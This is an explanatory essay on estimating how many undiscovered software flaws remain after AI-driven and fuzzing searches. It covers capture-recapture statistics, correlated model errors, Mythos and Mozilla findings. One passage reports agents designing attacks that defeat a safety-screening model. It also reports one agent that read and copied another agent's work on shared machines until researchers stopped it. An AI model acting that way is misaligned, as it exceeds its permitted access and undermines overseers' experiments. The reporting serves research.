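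One-off findings are common in AI searches. The security company Snyk (2026) ran Claude five times on the same code with the same instructions and compared the results with its own scanner's list. Claude reported 161 distinct issues that were not on the list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Snyk's list is not a complete record of real flaws, so some of the 80 may be genuine. Someone would have to check them before using them in Chao's formula.

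Fast repairs also inflate the bound, because some flaws that would have been reported twice are fixed before the second report. If this happened to 5 of the 10 duplicates in the Samba example, *f₁* would be 25 and *f₂* would be 5. The bound would rise from 50 to about 92 and might no longer be a lower bound.

The formula also works for categories of weakness. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) describes a catalogue of vulnerability categories whose makers required the formula's estimate of unseen categories to be less than one. A catalogue can pass this test while the software still contains many undiscovered flaws, since those flaws may all fall into known categories.

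*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses one-off reports to put an upper limit on the chance that a user will meet a bug nobody has seen. This is easy to confuse with Chao's use of them, but that chance can be small even if many rare bugs remain.

### From software inspections to AI audits

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues applied it to inspections, in which several people read a document and list its defects. Eick's group studied 13 reviews of requirements and designs and treated each inspector's list as a separate capture, according to Takamatsu and colleagues. The group could not yet tell how accurate its estimates were, because nobody knew how many defects the documents contained.

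Lionel Briand and colleagues later tested the method on four requirements documents. They put a known number of defects, from 15 to 29, into each one and had professionals inspect the documents. The defects were realistic because the people who wrote the documents had originally made them.

Such estimates were meant to help decide when to stop inspecting. If most of the known defects were found by only one inspector each, many others probably remain and the inspection should continue. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a usable estimate, and calls this the method's main problem. An organisation can now run four AI agents cheaply, but four copies of one model may not be an adequate substitute for four inspectors.

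Researchers also developed versions of the method that relax the equal-chance assumption. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow bugs to differ in how easy they are to find, testers to differ in skill, or both. Two of the three versions it lists as most studied and most effective are Chao's. The paper uses them to predict the total number of bugs in programs that are crowdtested, meaning tested by many outside workers. Allowing for differences in skill does not correct for testers all missing the same bugs.

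Daishiro Hirashima's *VSAT* (2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. According to Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), VSAT treats each of several audit "lenses" as a separate capture. If one model applies all the lenses, they may share its blind spots even when they look for different things. Theodoro also cites a project by Parit Kansal, who applied capture-recapture to language models checking data for wrong labels. The ranges were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

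Theodoro's own experiments concern a different problem, counting the actions of AI agents that are missing from every log, but they show how dependence affects estimates when the true number is known. In the main experiment, the programs that relayed two kinds of log failed at the same time, so both logs lost many of the same actions. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and estimates from the two logs fell short by 54 on average. The 95 per cent intervals made the estimates look precise, since they were typically less than four actions wide, but they contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

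Theodoro then added a different kind of record, the state the agents had left the system in. With it, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the same 277 runs. The new record missed anything the agents had later undone, but those gaps were largely unrelated to the failures that affected the logs. The equivalent in a search for flaws would be a second searcher that works differently and tends to miss different flaws.

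Using different kinds of record did not always help. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the third record couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19 per cent, but the intervals barely widened. Theodoro concludes that nobody can detect such a failure from the estimate itself, and that people can judge it only by examining how each record was produced and what could make the records miss the same things.

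## How independent are automated attackers?

Overlap alone can't show whether two searches were independent, but we can instead study the attackers. Automated attackers can find the same flaw because they run the same model, because their models were trained on similar text and use the same published methods, or because the flaw is easy enough for any competent attacker to find.

A defender learns much about the software only when attackers find the same flaw because it is easy to find. A human attacker or a new kind of tool will probably find that flaw too. Agreement that comes from a shared model or shared methods may disappear when a different attacker arrives. These causes usually operate together, but some experiments hold one of them fixed.

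### Copies of one model

Anthropic attributes the low variance among its agents to the fact that they differ only in their context, harness and underlying model. Eighteen agents that started at the same time gave a branch of code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", though they could have picked almost anything. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each make something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

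None of these agents was looking for flaws, and Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and don't all run Claude. But bug hunters who point the same popular model at the same project come close to reproducing the experiments' conditions.

In the repeated scans by Snyk, where 80 of Claude's 161 findings outside the scanner's list appeared in only one run, findings on the list were much more stable. Snyk had used five configurations of Claude, made up of different versions and effort settings, and ten small JavaScript applications with 44 listed flaws. When a configuration found a listed flaw, it usually found it every time: 134 of 158 such findings appeared in all five runs. (Both totals count a finding again for each configuration that made it.)

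The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast. Snyk credited a configuration with a listed flaw if it reported the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong place. For findings outside the list, Snyk counted two reports as the same only if they matched in type, file and line. A model that reported one problem twice with different line numbers would therefore seem to have made two unstable findings.

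The number of findings outside the list also varied a lot between configurations. One configuration of Opus, the larger of the two models, made only 5, all of which appeared more than once. One configuration of Sonnet made 60, of which 37 appeared only once.

A finding that appears in only one run may be a bad guess, but it may also be a real flaw that is hard to find. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw in any one run. Over five runs, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding the flaw at least once, and in about 61 per cent of those cases it finds the flaw only once. Discarding one-off findings would therefore discard many of the flaws that other attackers are also likely to miss.

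Repetition also doesn't prove that a finding is real. In one application, all 25 runs reported SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. This was a false positive, because the function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed, and Snyk thinks this one is probably real. The runs agreed equally in both cases, so a maintainer couldn't use their agreement to distinguish the false report from the probably real one.

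Repeated runs can also miss the same flaws every time. On the largest application, one Opus configuration gave the same results in all five runs, and every run missed all the listed path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Estimating the total from the overlap between those runs would have led to the conclusion that no flaws were left to find.

### A shared library of methods

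Attackers that run different models may still start from the same published work. *Claudini* (2026) tested how much this matters when AI agents design attacks on language models. The agents wrote algorithms that search for a short text that makes a model produce a chosen output. A score called the loss measured how far the model was from producing that output, so lower was better.

The researchers tested two agents, giving each either 33 earlier attack methods with their results or only one well-known method and internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with the single method. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 with the single method. The agents with the library began from the strongest published method, which explains some of the gap, but the agents with one method did not catch up. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of the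 method it had, while Opus found another published method online.

Most of the progress in these experiments came from combining parts of existing methods and tuning them, and new ideas were rare. If other attacking agents work the same way, the published literature will shape what they try, and attackers who have read the same papers will be less independent than they appear.

But a shared library did not always lead to the same result. In two separate runs against a model that screens requests for safety, Opus produced very different algorithms, which succeeded on 75 and 80 per cent of the test queries. In another setting, Opus and Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company, independently arrived at the same idea. The researchers suggest that this idea may be a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve. Both agents had the same task and scoring, so their agreement is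 weak evidence about what an attacker with other aims would design.

During the experiments, one GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was running on the same computers, read its current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. If they had missed the copying, they could have mistaken the resulting similarity for convergence.

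### Eight models and 265 known flaws

Testing several models on the same set of flaws can show how much their failures overlap. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, SecPRBench, which contains 265 real code changes from nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all the changes introduced a vulnerability, and a few were repairs that failed to remove one. Each agent saw the change, its description and the rest of the code, with no hint about the flaw. An agent got credit only if Claude Opus 5.5 judged that it had explained the cause correctly.

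| Model | Flaws found | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 21.9% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 23.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 44.2% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 44.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 67.5% |

If the models missed flaws independently, the chance that all eight missed a given flaw would be the product of their miss rates, which is about 0.00019. Across 265 flaws, that predicts 0.05 flaws missed by all eight, but the actual number was 23.

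The weaker models found almost nothing that the stronger ones missed. The top four together missed 24 flaws. If the models' misses had been independent, the other four would have found about 23 of those, but they found one.

Two models from the same company overlapped even more. GPT-6 sol found 202 flaws and missed only four of the 148 that the older GPT-5.6 sol found. If their finds were independent, it would have missed about 35. Both models found the other 144, so the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives a total of 202 × 148 / 144, or about 208 flaws. The benchmark contains 265, so the estimate is 57 too low.

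Differences in difficulty could explain why all eight models missed 23 of the flaws. Suppose each model had only a 5 per cent chance of finding each of the 35 hardest flaws. All eight would then miss the same 23 or so, even if their results were independent. A shared blind spot could also explain the 23. They might be flaws that a human reviewer would find as easily as the rest, but that language models tend to misread because they learned from similar code and explanations of it.

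Yang and colleagues list both possibilities and add that the standard for a correct answer may have been too strict for some flaws, or that the judge may have made the same error with every model. Their data can't distinguish between these four explanations, but the data do show that the models rarely overlooked the relevant code. In 68 per cent of misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause.

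In one curl flaw, for example, a request kept pointing to memory after the program had freed it. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file, but four said that the program failed to free the memory, and the three GPT agents called it a logic error. Difficulty alone could explain why all eight failed, but their agreement on wrong explanations suggests that they also reason alike, since one might otherwise expect more varied mistakes. One flaw is weak evidence for this, however.

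Yang and colleagues reran Opus 5.5 in a security harness published by Anthropic, using the 23 tasks that all eight models had failed. The runs finished on 22 tasks and found six of the missed flaws, so the model was already capable of finding those six. The harness made it search more widely, and each successful report contained between 14 and 32 findings, which someone would have to sort through. A security harness from OpenAI, running GPT-5.6 sol, found none of the 23 flaws.

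Somebody had already found, reported and fixed each of the 265 flaws, so the benchmark leaves out any flaw that no one has found yet. Flaws that every attacker misses could be much more common among those still undiscovered.

### Mistakes that different models share

Outside security, researchers have more data on whether models from different companies fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

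Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. If the same holds for finding flaws, attackers may become less independent as their models improve.

Some wrong answers are tempting, and people might choose them too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) partially checks this with questions that 100 people had also answered. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their disagreements were independent.

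Kohli then grouped the questions by how much the people had disagreed, as a measure of difficulty, and shuffled each model's errors within the groups. This kept any agreement that came from difficulty and removed the rest. The average correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explained little of the agreement, which suggests that most of it comes from something the models have in common. However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and the questions were not about software.

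The correlation can be turned into an equivalent number of independent voters:

effective voters = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is their average correlation. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, assuming the people are interchangeable.

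Forecasting errors are also more correlated between models than between people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A defender might hope to get independent searchers by buying models from different companies. The benefit may be small. In Kohli's data, the three most closely correlated pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation can change little. Their formula concerns two models that accept the same false statement, but it also works for two searches that miss the same flaw. If the searches miss shares *a* and *b* of all flaws, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

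share missed by both = *a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

If two searches each miss a quarter of the flaws, and their misses are independent, both will miss 6.25 per cent of the flaws. In one of their tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If the searches' misses were correlated to the same degree, both would miss 13 per cent of the flaws with models from the same family and 11 per cent with models from different families. Choosing a second searcher from a different family would help slightly, but choosing a more accurate one might help more.

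Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2 per cent), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and a few errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, but the result fits the pattern in SecPRBench. A defender who finds that any two attackers overlap only moderately may still underestimate how much all of them miss.

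### Could other models have found what Mythos found?

In all these tests, the researchers chose the question or the piece of code. Real attackers must also decide where to look, and a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows how much that matters. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, gave access only to selected organisations, and said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Two that it showcased were a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. If cheap models could have found the same flaws, many attackers might soon converge on those flaws.

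Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, argued that much of the ability was already widely available. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving small, cheap models only the function containing each flaw and some context. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. Results varied on the OpenBSD flaw. One model worked out the full problem, another worked out part of it, and a third labeled the code secure.

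Critics pointed out that a model may report a flaw simply because someone asked it to look for one. So Fort repeated the FreeBSD test with the repaired function, and most of the models still reported it as vulnerable, three of them in every run. Different models had again converged on the same false claim. Their most common argument was that a certain length could be negative and so pass the new check, which is impossible in that code.

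The security company Semgrep objected that Fort had already done the hard part by selecting the function and adding hints. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models eight times each, giving them the whole file and asking them to find the vulnerability. No model gave a fully correct account of either flaw. The models did much better when they saw only the relevant function, which supports both Fort's claim that they can recognise such flaws and Semgrep's claim that finding them is harder.

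When given whole files, the models also tended to find different flaws. Qwen 3.6-plus named the right OpenBSD function in all eight runs, though usually as a secondary finding, while Claude Opus 4.6 never named it. On FreeBSD, Opus named the right function in seven runs, each time after an incorrect first answer, and Qwen named it in one. Two attackers using these models could therefore have found different flaws, even though both models did well on either flaw when given only the function that contained it.

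Fort replied with a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a model, one at a time. *System Over Model* reports tests of six models on the whole FreeBSD file, with three runs each. All six found the flaw at least once, and two found it every time. The scanner's instructions were written with this kind of memory error in mind, so the models still had more help than Semgrep's did. But the scanner also scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel and found new bugs, some of which the maintainers have confirmed. Two were in the same subsystem as the flaw Mythos had found.

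Fort's later *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* gives a public tally of three catalogued vulnerabilities for each of the two companies in one FreeBSD release cycle. That suggests similar productivity, but equal counts don't show that the two systems would find the same flaws. Testing that would require running both on the same version of the code and comparing their complete lists of findings.

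The dispute may help explain why the evidence on overlap looks inconsistent. Echo's three models searched whole projects and had only one of 121 issues in common, whereas the agents in SecPRBench received the exact change that contained the flaw and succeeded or failed together. Differences in where attackers look can hide how similarly they judge the same code. Scanning every file removes much of the difference in where they look. If more attackers can scan this way, they will probably report more of the same flaws and miss more of the same ones. Fort found that some of the OpenSSL flaws AISLE had discovered earlier were missed by all six models.

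## Does automated search run out of new flaws?

Automated search can run day and night, so a defender might hope to keep it going until no flaws are left. Fuzzing offers the longest record of such attempts. Google has fuzzed its own and other people's software continuously since December 2016, on more than 25,000 machines. By 2020 this fuzzing had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects, as Böhme and Falk (2020) reported in *Fuzzing*.

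### How a fuzzing campaign works

A developer first writes a short driver program that passes inputs to the code under test, and collects some sample inputs, known as seeds. For an image library, the seeds might be a few small pictures. The fuzzer then repeats four steps, often more than a thousand times a second:

1. Pick a seed and change it at random, for instance by flipping some bits.
2. Run the program on the altered input.
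3. Record which branches of the code ran. If the input reached a new branch, add it to the seeds.
4. If the program crashed, or a memory checker noticed an illegal access, save the input for a developer to examine.

The third step speeds up the search, because an input that gets past one check in the code becomes a starting point for getting past the next. The campaign's coverage is the amount of code that its inputs have reached. A fuzzer can't find flaws in code it never reaches. It also tends to miss flaws that cause no visible error, as Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The History Is the Detector*. For example, a program that passes an attacker's text to the command line may appear to run normally.

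A fuzzing campaign has no natural end. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) considers stopping when coverage grows too slowly, say by fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. But discoveries can slow down because few flaws are left or because the remaining ones are hard to reach, and this rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Testing as a search for species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey insects in a rain forest. A few common species fill most of the traps, and most species are so rare that the survey misses them. In *STADS*, short for "software testing as species discovery", Böhme (2018) applied the ecologists' statistics to fuzzing. Each input counts as one trapped insect, and each distinct program behaviour counts as a species. Depending on what the tester wants to know, a species might be a path through the code or a bug.

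One quantity that ecologists estimate is the discovery probability, the chance that the next insect belongs to a species nobody has caught yet. The Good–Turing estimate of it is very simple:

discovery probability ≈ *f₁* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f₁* is the number of species seen exactly once. Suppose a fuzzer has run 1,000,000 inputs, and 50 paths through the program have each appeared exactly once. The estimate is 50 / 1,000,000, or 0.00005, so about one input in 20,000 should reveal a new path.

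To see why this works, we can imagine shuffling the million inputs and looking at the last one. It is a discovery only if no other input took the same path. Fifty inputs meet that condition, so the chance that one of them comes last is 50 in a million. The next input should have almost the same chance of being a discovery.

The estimate doesn't show how many paths remain. Fifty undiscovered paths that each turn up once in a million inputs give a discovery probability of 0.00005, and so do 50,000 paths that each turn up once in a billion.

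Böhme mainly applies the estimate to campaigns that have found no flaws. A first crash would be a new species, so its probability can't exceed the probability of finding any new species. Böhme imagines a client who wants that probability to be below one in 100 million. Google's fuzzing service was then running some 10 trillion inputs a day for about 50 projects, or roughly 200 billion each. At that rate, a project at the client's limit could still show 2,000 new behaviours a day, and any of them might be a flaw.

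The calculation also assumes that a species is equally likely to turn up at any point in the campaign. A fuzzer that adds to its seeds breaks this assumption, since its early finds change what it tries later. Böhme calls this adaptive bias. In tests on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates still became more accurate as the campaigns went on.

### The exponential cost of new flaws

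Böhme and Falk studied how the number of discoveries grows with computing power. They ran two fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. Twenty-five of the programs each contained a known vulnerability, so they could count how many of these the fuzzer had found at any point.

They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding steadily more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines, because each doubling added about the same number of vulnerabilities. A straight line, with the number of machines on a logarithmic scale, accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in the vulnerability counts. Crashes and coverage mostly followed the same pattern.

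Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Suppose a month of fuzzing on Google's 25,000 machines no longer finds new bugs. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker using the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

They simulated experiments on that scale by recording ordinary campaigns and compressing the timeline, so that six hours on one machine stood in for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. Since real machines can't, finding new flaws should take more computing than it did in the simulation.

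### Agreement when most flaws remain

A made-up example shows how this makes collisions common. Suppose a program has 100 flaws in ten groups of ten. A random input has a one in a thousand chance of triggering each flaw in the first group, one in ten thousand for each flaw in the second, and so on down to one in a trillion for the tenth. Two searchers independently fuzz the program with the same number of inputs each.

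| Inputs per searcher | Flaws each finds | Flaws both find | Share of one list that is also on the other | Flaws neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 17 | 14 | 81% | 79 |
| 1 million | 37 | 34 | 91% | 59 |
| 100 million | 57 | 54 | 94% | 39 |

Each searcher finds ten more flaws for every tenfold increase in inputs. Their lists overlap more as the search grows, because both searchers have worked through the same groups of easy flaws and differ only in the hardest ones they can reach. At a million inputs, nine-tenths of the flaws on each list are also on the other, but most flaws are still undiscovered. The Lincoln–Petersen formula would give an estimate of 41 flaws in total, and Chao's lower bound would be about 43.

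The agreement arises only because some flaws are much easier to trigger than others. Flaws in real programs won't fall into such neat groups, but the straight lines in Böhme and Falk's data are what we would expect if flaws were spread over many levels of difficulty in roughly this way.

### Estimating where a search will end

A defender who could estimate the most that a fuzzer will ever reach would know how close the campaign was to finished. Researchers usually try to estimate this for code coverage, because bugs are too scarce to give good statistics. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, 2022) compared 10 fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between how much code a fuzzer covered and how many bugs it found.

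Coverage rarely stops growing. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which used more than a century of processor time. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of time, it levelled off visibly for only one program. For most of the others, it kept rising in a straight line.

The same growth looks like a plateau on an ordinary time scale, so five months without new coverage is weak evidence of a ceiling. Liyanage and colleagues checked 138 projects in Google's fuzzing service and found that coverage had not risen in five months for 72 per cent of them. If coverage grows by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in time, a project that has already had five years of fuzzing should gain only about 3.5 per cent of that amount in five more months.

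The researchers then tested seven statistical estimators of the ceiling, including three versions of Chao's. On small programs, which a fuzzer can cover completely, the estimates eventually came close to the true ceiling. On larger programs, the estimators kept predicting ceilings that were too low, which Liyanage and colleagues call "false peaks". The figures below count basic blocks, which are short stretches of code without branches, for the video program ffmpeg and the data-reading library jsoncpp.

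| Program | Fuzzing time | Blocks covered | Estimates of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15 minutes | 13,900 | 13,943 to 13,992 |
| ffmpeg | 1 day | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 |
| ffmpeg | 1 week | 22,555 | 22,685 to 75,424 |
| jsoncpp | 3 hours | 1,095 | 1,095 |
| jsoncpp | 1 day | 1,113 | 1,113 |
| jsoncpp | 1 week | 1,124 | 1,124 |

After three hours of fuzzing jsoncpp, all seven estimators indicated that the fuzzer had covered everything it could. They indicated the same after a day and after a week, although the total was higher each time. Early estimates can also be much too high. After 15 minutes on the image library jasper, the fuzzer had covered 3,560 blocks, and one version of Chao's estimator put the maximum at 11,213. After a week, the fuzzer had covered only 4,584.

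Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, designed a more demanding test. They planned to generate 100 artificial programs of about 100,000 lines each, with a known true ceiling, and compare that ceiling with the results of 12 estimators. They also planned to change how they grouped the data on 32 real programs, for instance by the hour rather than by the quarter-hour, which should make little difference to a reliable estimate. The paper is a registered report, which researchers publish before running the experiment, so it has hypotheses but no findings.

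In the later paper *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers fitted six statistical distributions to data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution estimated reachable coverage no more accurately than the older methods did. A defender can therefore have a model that closely fits the finds so far and still be wrong about how many are to come.

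Another proposal is to trust the estimates only once the number of code elements seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice, when supporters expect the adaptive bias to be small. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to check this by comparing ordinary fuzzers with fuzzers that ignore coverage. In the made-up program above, flaws seen once outnumber those seen twice by about two to one until the search nears the rarest group, so the rule would at least not end that search early.

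Even if we knew exactly how much code a fuzzer could cover, we would not know how many flaws it could find, because it can run a line many times without supplying the value that makes it fail. In experiments of up to 72 hours in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026), two of the fuzzers kept finding bugs while coverage stayed largely flat.

### New methods on old code

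A search method is saturated when it has almost stopped finding anything new, but the flaws are exhausted only when no method could find more. Böhme and Falk encountered saturation while preparing their experiments. LibFuzzer stopped making progress almost immediately when it started from the seeds that many projects had built up over earlier campaigns, so they had to delete those seeds to measure any progress.

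When one search method stops finding new flaws in a program, another may still find some. OpenSSL is a good test because it is in Google's standard set of programs for evaluating fuzzers, and people have also audited it heavily. AISLE's AI system still found the twelve flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026.

Changing how a fuzzer works can also be enough to find new flaws. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a fuzzer run by several AI agents. The fuzzer found three flaws that Google's fuzzing set-up had missed in cJSON, a small library for reading data. Of the four other fuzzers compared, one found one of these flaws and the rest found none.

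Firefox had a larger jump. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 22 security flaws from this work in version 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that it then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 more in version 150. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025.

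The 271 flaws show that fuzzing, human review and two weeks of Opus had missed a lot. They don't show that Opus had reached its limit, because nobody had run it until it stopped finding new flaws. In the comments under LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a former AI researcher objected that Mozilla had not run both models on the same code under the same conditions. Even the remaining 152 fixes in April were seven times the 2025 monthly average, which suggests that Mozilla was also working much harder on security than before.

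The Linux kernel shows a similar rise. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that people found around 500 vulnerabilities per release at version 6.9, about 1,200 at 7.0 and nearly 2,000 at 7.2. The article stresses that finding more vulnerabilities doesn't mean the kernel contains more. Some may have been there for years.

These counts can exaggerate how much danger remained. Some of the Linux flaws are in drivers for old hardware that probably has no users on current kernels. Severity ratings can also be too high. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 90.6 per cent of those checked were real, but only 62.4 per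 cent were as severe as the model had estimated.

False reports are a bigger problem for some other systems. Wu and colleagues built a scanner by turning 2,710 past repairs of serious flaws into 1,033 rules, each describing a risky operation and what makes it unsafe. A simple program finds every place in the code that matches a rule, a language model judges each match, and an AI agent then tries to trigger the suspected flaw. Across 14 projects, the model reported 2,933 flaws. The agent had examined 2,125 of them, rejecting 1,099 and obtaining a crash or other visible evidence for 644.

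The same scanner started from 20,357 places in OpenSSL and reported 20 suspected flaws. The agent examined 16, got visible evidence for five and confirmed that an attacker could exploit two. Anyone comparing counts of flaws needs to know which stage each count comes from.

### Ten scans of one library

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating a search with AI. They used GPT-5 mini to scan an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same settings. Each time, the model judged the same 8,115 places in the code.

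Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together they reported 243 different ones, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. On average, the second scan added 32 new findings, the third added 18, and later scans added fewer still. Five scans found 86 per cent of the ten-scan total. Chao's formula, applied to the counts of rare findings, gave a ceiling of about 302.

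The search was therefore approaching saturation, but it had missed known flaws. Pillow's maintainers had since disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that old version, and the ten scans found four of them. Sixteen of the others never reached the model, because the rules failed to pick out 14 and a cost-saving filter removed two. Repeating the scan would not have found any of the sixteen, so Wu and colleagues describe 302 as the number of findings their scanner can reach. They had not tested how many of those findings were real.

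A better model would not have helped with the sixteen either. The researchers gave the same 8,115 places to three other OpenAI models, and the ten GPT-5 mini scans had already reported 97 to 99 per cent of what each model found.

Changing the search method makes more difference. Wu and colleagues collected 64 vulnerabilities that the makers of the encryption library wolfSSL fixed after a certain version, and then scanned that version. Their scanner found 33 with GPT-5 mini, and a second model brought the total to 35. Three other security harnesses, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa, found eight more between them, although none found more than 22 on its own. All the systems missed the remaining 21, four of which were in parts of the code that none of them could read.

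The 14 projects also included the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The scanner reported six suspected flaws in Claude Code and 47 in Codex. The researchers' agent confirmed one of the six as exploitable and none of the 47. These low confirmed counts are little evidence that the coding agents are safe, because the scanner's rules cover risky operations in code and leave out design and configuration errors. A prompt injection that works without any bug in the code would not match a rule.

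### Mozilla's case for finding them all

Mozilla draws a much more hopeful conclusion from its experience. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

Any fixed piece of software contains a finite number of flaws, but that is also true of the made-up program above and of a program with a million flaws, so Mozilla's argument needs more than finiteness. Its engineers had found no type of flaw that people can detect but Mythos can't. They also hadn't seen Mythos find any flaw that a top human researcher couldn't have found. They attribute this to people writing software such as Firefox in separate parts that a person can reason about. If they are right, flaws beyond human understanding should be rare, and defenders who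 find everything a machine can find will leave human attackers very little to exploit.

Mozilla also argues that making flaws cheaper to find helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months looking for it, while a defender has to find them all, which was too expensive when each one took weeks of an expert's time.

The number of inputs needed to find new flaws grows exponentially, which supports part of this. Suppose a defender runs 100 million inputs on the made-up program and repairs all 57 flaws that turn up. An attacker who then runs a million inputs with the same fuzzer has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding anything, although 43 flaws remain. An attacker who also runs 100 million inputs should expect to find about three. A defender who searches much harder than the attackers can therefore be fairly safe from them without finding every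 flaw.

This protection depends on the attacker using the same method. A model that reads the code may easily spot a flaw that a fuzzer would trigger once in a trillion inputs, and a later model may easily find flaws that today's models overlook. Mozilla's figures are a reason for caution, because a new model found 271 flaws within weeks of earlier work that found 22. The engineers' comparison with human researchers covers only flaws that somebody has found, so it can't rule out others that both people and Mythos miss.

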